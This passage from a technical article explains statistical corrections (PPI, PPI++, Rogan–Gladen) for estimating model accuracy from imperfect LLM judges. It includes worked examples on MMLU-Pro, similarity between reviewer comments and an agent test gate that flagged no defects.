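estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted among unlabelled outputs − share accepted in the labelled sample)

Suppose the checker accepts 72% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. People label another 200 at random and find 155 correct. The checker accepts 140 of the 200, with 16 false negatives and 1 false positive. Its acceptance rate is two points higher on the unlabelled outputs than on the labelled ones, which suggests that slightly more of the unlabelled outputs are correct. The weight λ determines how far to raise the estimate:

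| Method | λ | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0 | 77.5% |
| PPI++ | about 0.7 | 78.9% |
| PPI | 1 | 79.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J, about 1.14 | 79.8% |

The last row uses a result from Fiedler (2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator has this form with λ = 1/J, which grows without limit as J approaches zero. PPI++ instead uses the λ that minimises the variance. This λ approaches zero as J does, so the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from the hand labels alone.

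Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the checker is perfect. For accept-or-reject verdicts, PPI++ has the lowest possible variance under their assumptions. In simulations where the FPR and FNR were both 40%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

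They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points, almost the whole scale, with Rogan–Gladen. But each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula gives an interval 23 to 26 points wide from that many votes alone. So although PPI++ gave much narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen, there is no sign that these weak judges added useful information to the votes.

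When labels are scarce, another option is to limit the error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Each error rate must stay within a 75% interval calculated from the labelled cases. This can bias the estimates somewhat but reduces their variance. The paper reports up to about 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, or a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that treats the judge's high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts separately reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%.

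### When the labels come from somewhere else

PPI++ needs a random sample of labelled outputs from the model being scored. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use labels from a set with a different share of correct answers, as long as the checker's FPR and FNR are the same on that set as on the outputs being scored.

Suppose a judge has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, and the model's true accuracy is 50%. The judge accepts 60% of the model's outputs. If 25% of the answers in the labelled set are correct, the judge accepts 45% of that set and overstates the set's accuracy by 20 points. PPI subtracts those 20 points and estimates the model's accuracy at 40%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%.

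The Rogan–Gladen estimator is the better choice when only the base rate has changed. It is also the natural choice when an auditor has collected fixed numbers of correct and wrong cases, because the share of correct answers in such a set doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Both uses require the checker's error rates to stay the same, but these rates often change from one model to another.

If the rates do change, the correction carries the difference into the corrected score. Suppose the labelled cases come from model B, but the score belongs to model A. In terms of the FPR and FNR, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is:

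bias = [(1 − a) × (FPR for A − FPR for B) − a × (FNR for A − FNR for B)] / J for B

A checker might have a false-negative rate of 10% on B's answers and 15% on A's, with a false-positive rate of 2% on both. If A's true accuracy is 80%, correcting A's score with the rates measured on B's answers makes A look 4.5 points worse than it is. A comparison between A and B is off by the same amount, because only A's corrected score is biased.

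Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplied the labels. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it was accurate and led to the correct answer. Fiedler used one third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the models. These are the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge:

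| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

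Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts favoured Qwen, and correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates made Qwen's apparent lead much larger. In the labelled set, the judge rejected only 1.2% of Qwen's correct answers but 25.4% of Gemma's. It may have rejected some of these answers because their reasoning was flawed, but the answer key would still count them as correct because the final answer was right. The estimates are medians over repeated resampling, so subtracting one from another doesn't always give the reported difference.

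Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ identified the better model with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but it overstated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when J is that low.

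Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but two models can have the same J and different error rates. If one model's FPR is five points higher and its FNR is five points lower, J is unchanged, but both differences push its corrected score upwards when the other model's rates are used. On the engineering questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the FPR was 36.3% for Gemma and 20.4% for Qwen. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's rates gave it an apparent lead of 20.8 points, when its true lead was 1.2. Auditors should therefore compare the FPR and FNR separately.

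Applying the same error rates to two models can mislead when their scores are close, even if their error rates are similar. On the mathematics questions, Gemma was truly 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. For comparing two models, labelling some of each model's answers and using PPI++ is the better default. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction makes sense only after the auditor has checked the false-positive and false-negative rates on both models, and only if the expected bias is small compared with the difference being measured.

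### A correction that depends on three errors

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen estimator to study how often reviewers of scientific papers make the same criticism. The 65,704 pairs of review comments were too many to label by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the comments in each pair were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Counting "similar" as the positive verdict, its FNR was 12.9%, its FPR was 3.2%, and J was 0.84.

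The correction barely changed the share of similar pairs among comments from different AI reviewers (20.7% to 20.9%), but it lowered the share among comments from different human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4%. After the correction, AI reviewers appeared to repeat one another about six times as often as humans did, up from three and a half times.

That ratio depends heavily on the three false positives among the 94 dissimilar pairs. With one false positive instead of three, the corrected share for humans would be 5.7% and the ratio about four. With five, the share would be 0.8% and the ratio more than twenty. The human figure is this sensitive because the raw share of 6.0% is not far above the FPR. Kim and colleagues account for this in their 95% interval for humans, 0% to 7.7%. The interval for AI reviewers, 16.2% to 25.4%, is well above that, so the finding that AI reviewers overlap more is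 much better supported than the sixfold ratio.

The intervals don't account for any difference in error rates between the labelled pairs and the rest. The labelled set contained no pairs of two human comments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the transfer of the rates "a plausible but untested assumption". In 27 (29%) of the labelled set's 94 dissimilar pairs, both comments criticised the same part of the paper in different ways, compared with about 9% of the human pairs that the judge called dissimilar. If all three false positives came from those 27 harder pairs, the FPR on human pairs would be about 1%, and the corrected share would be 5.9%, almost the same as the raw figure. A few dozen labelled human pairs would have given a rough test of the assumption, though a precise FPR would need several hundred.

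### A checker with nothing to correct

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. An automatic gate decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while an analyst who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

Zhang and colleagues count a flagged defect as positive, but the result is the same if acceptance is positive. The gate accepted every conversation, so p is 100%. It also accepted all the faulty ones, so its FPR is 100% and its FNR is 0%:

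a = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1 − 0) = 0/0

No correction can recover the share of faulty conversations from these verdicts. The count of 23 defects doesn't give that share either, because one conversation can contain several defects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that zero flags from a gate can't put any bound on the true defect rate without independent human data. For example, if an earlier human audit had shown that the gate caught 20% of faulty conversations and never flagged a good one, zero flags in 100 conversations would give a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the share that were faulty. In their case, there was no evidence that the gate could catch these defects.

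They also consider a gate that flags 10% of conversations. If it catches 18% to 22% of defects and has a specificity of 95% to 100%, the formula gives a true defect rate of 29% to 56%. They present this only as an illustration, because nobody had measured the specificity, and the 18% to 22% is a share of recurring defect patterns, not of faulty conversations. Using it to correct a share of conversations mixes two denominators.

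The gate missed the defects mainly because its developers had built it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored each conversation for quality, but the gate ignored those scores. The language model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, all of which the gate passed. The notes may contain information about defects that the gate's verdicts lack. To estimate the defect rate from them, an auditor would first have to label a sample of conversations and measure how often the notes appear with and without a real defect.
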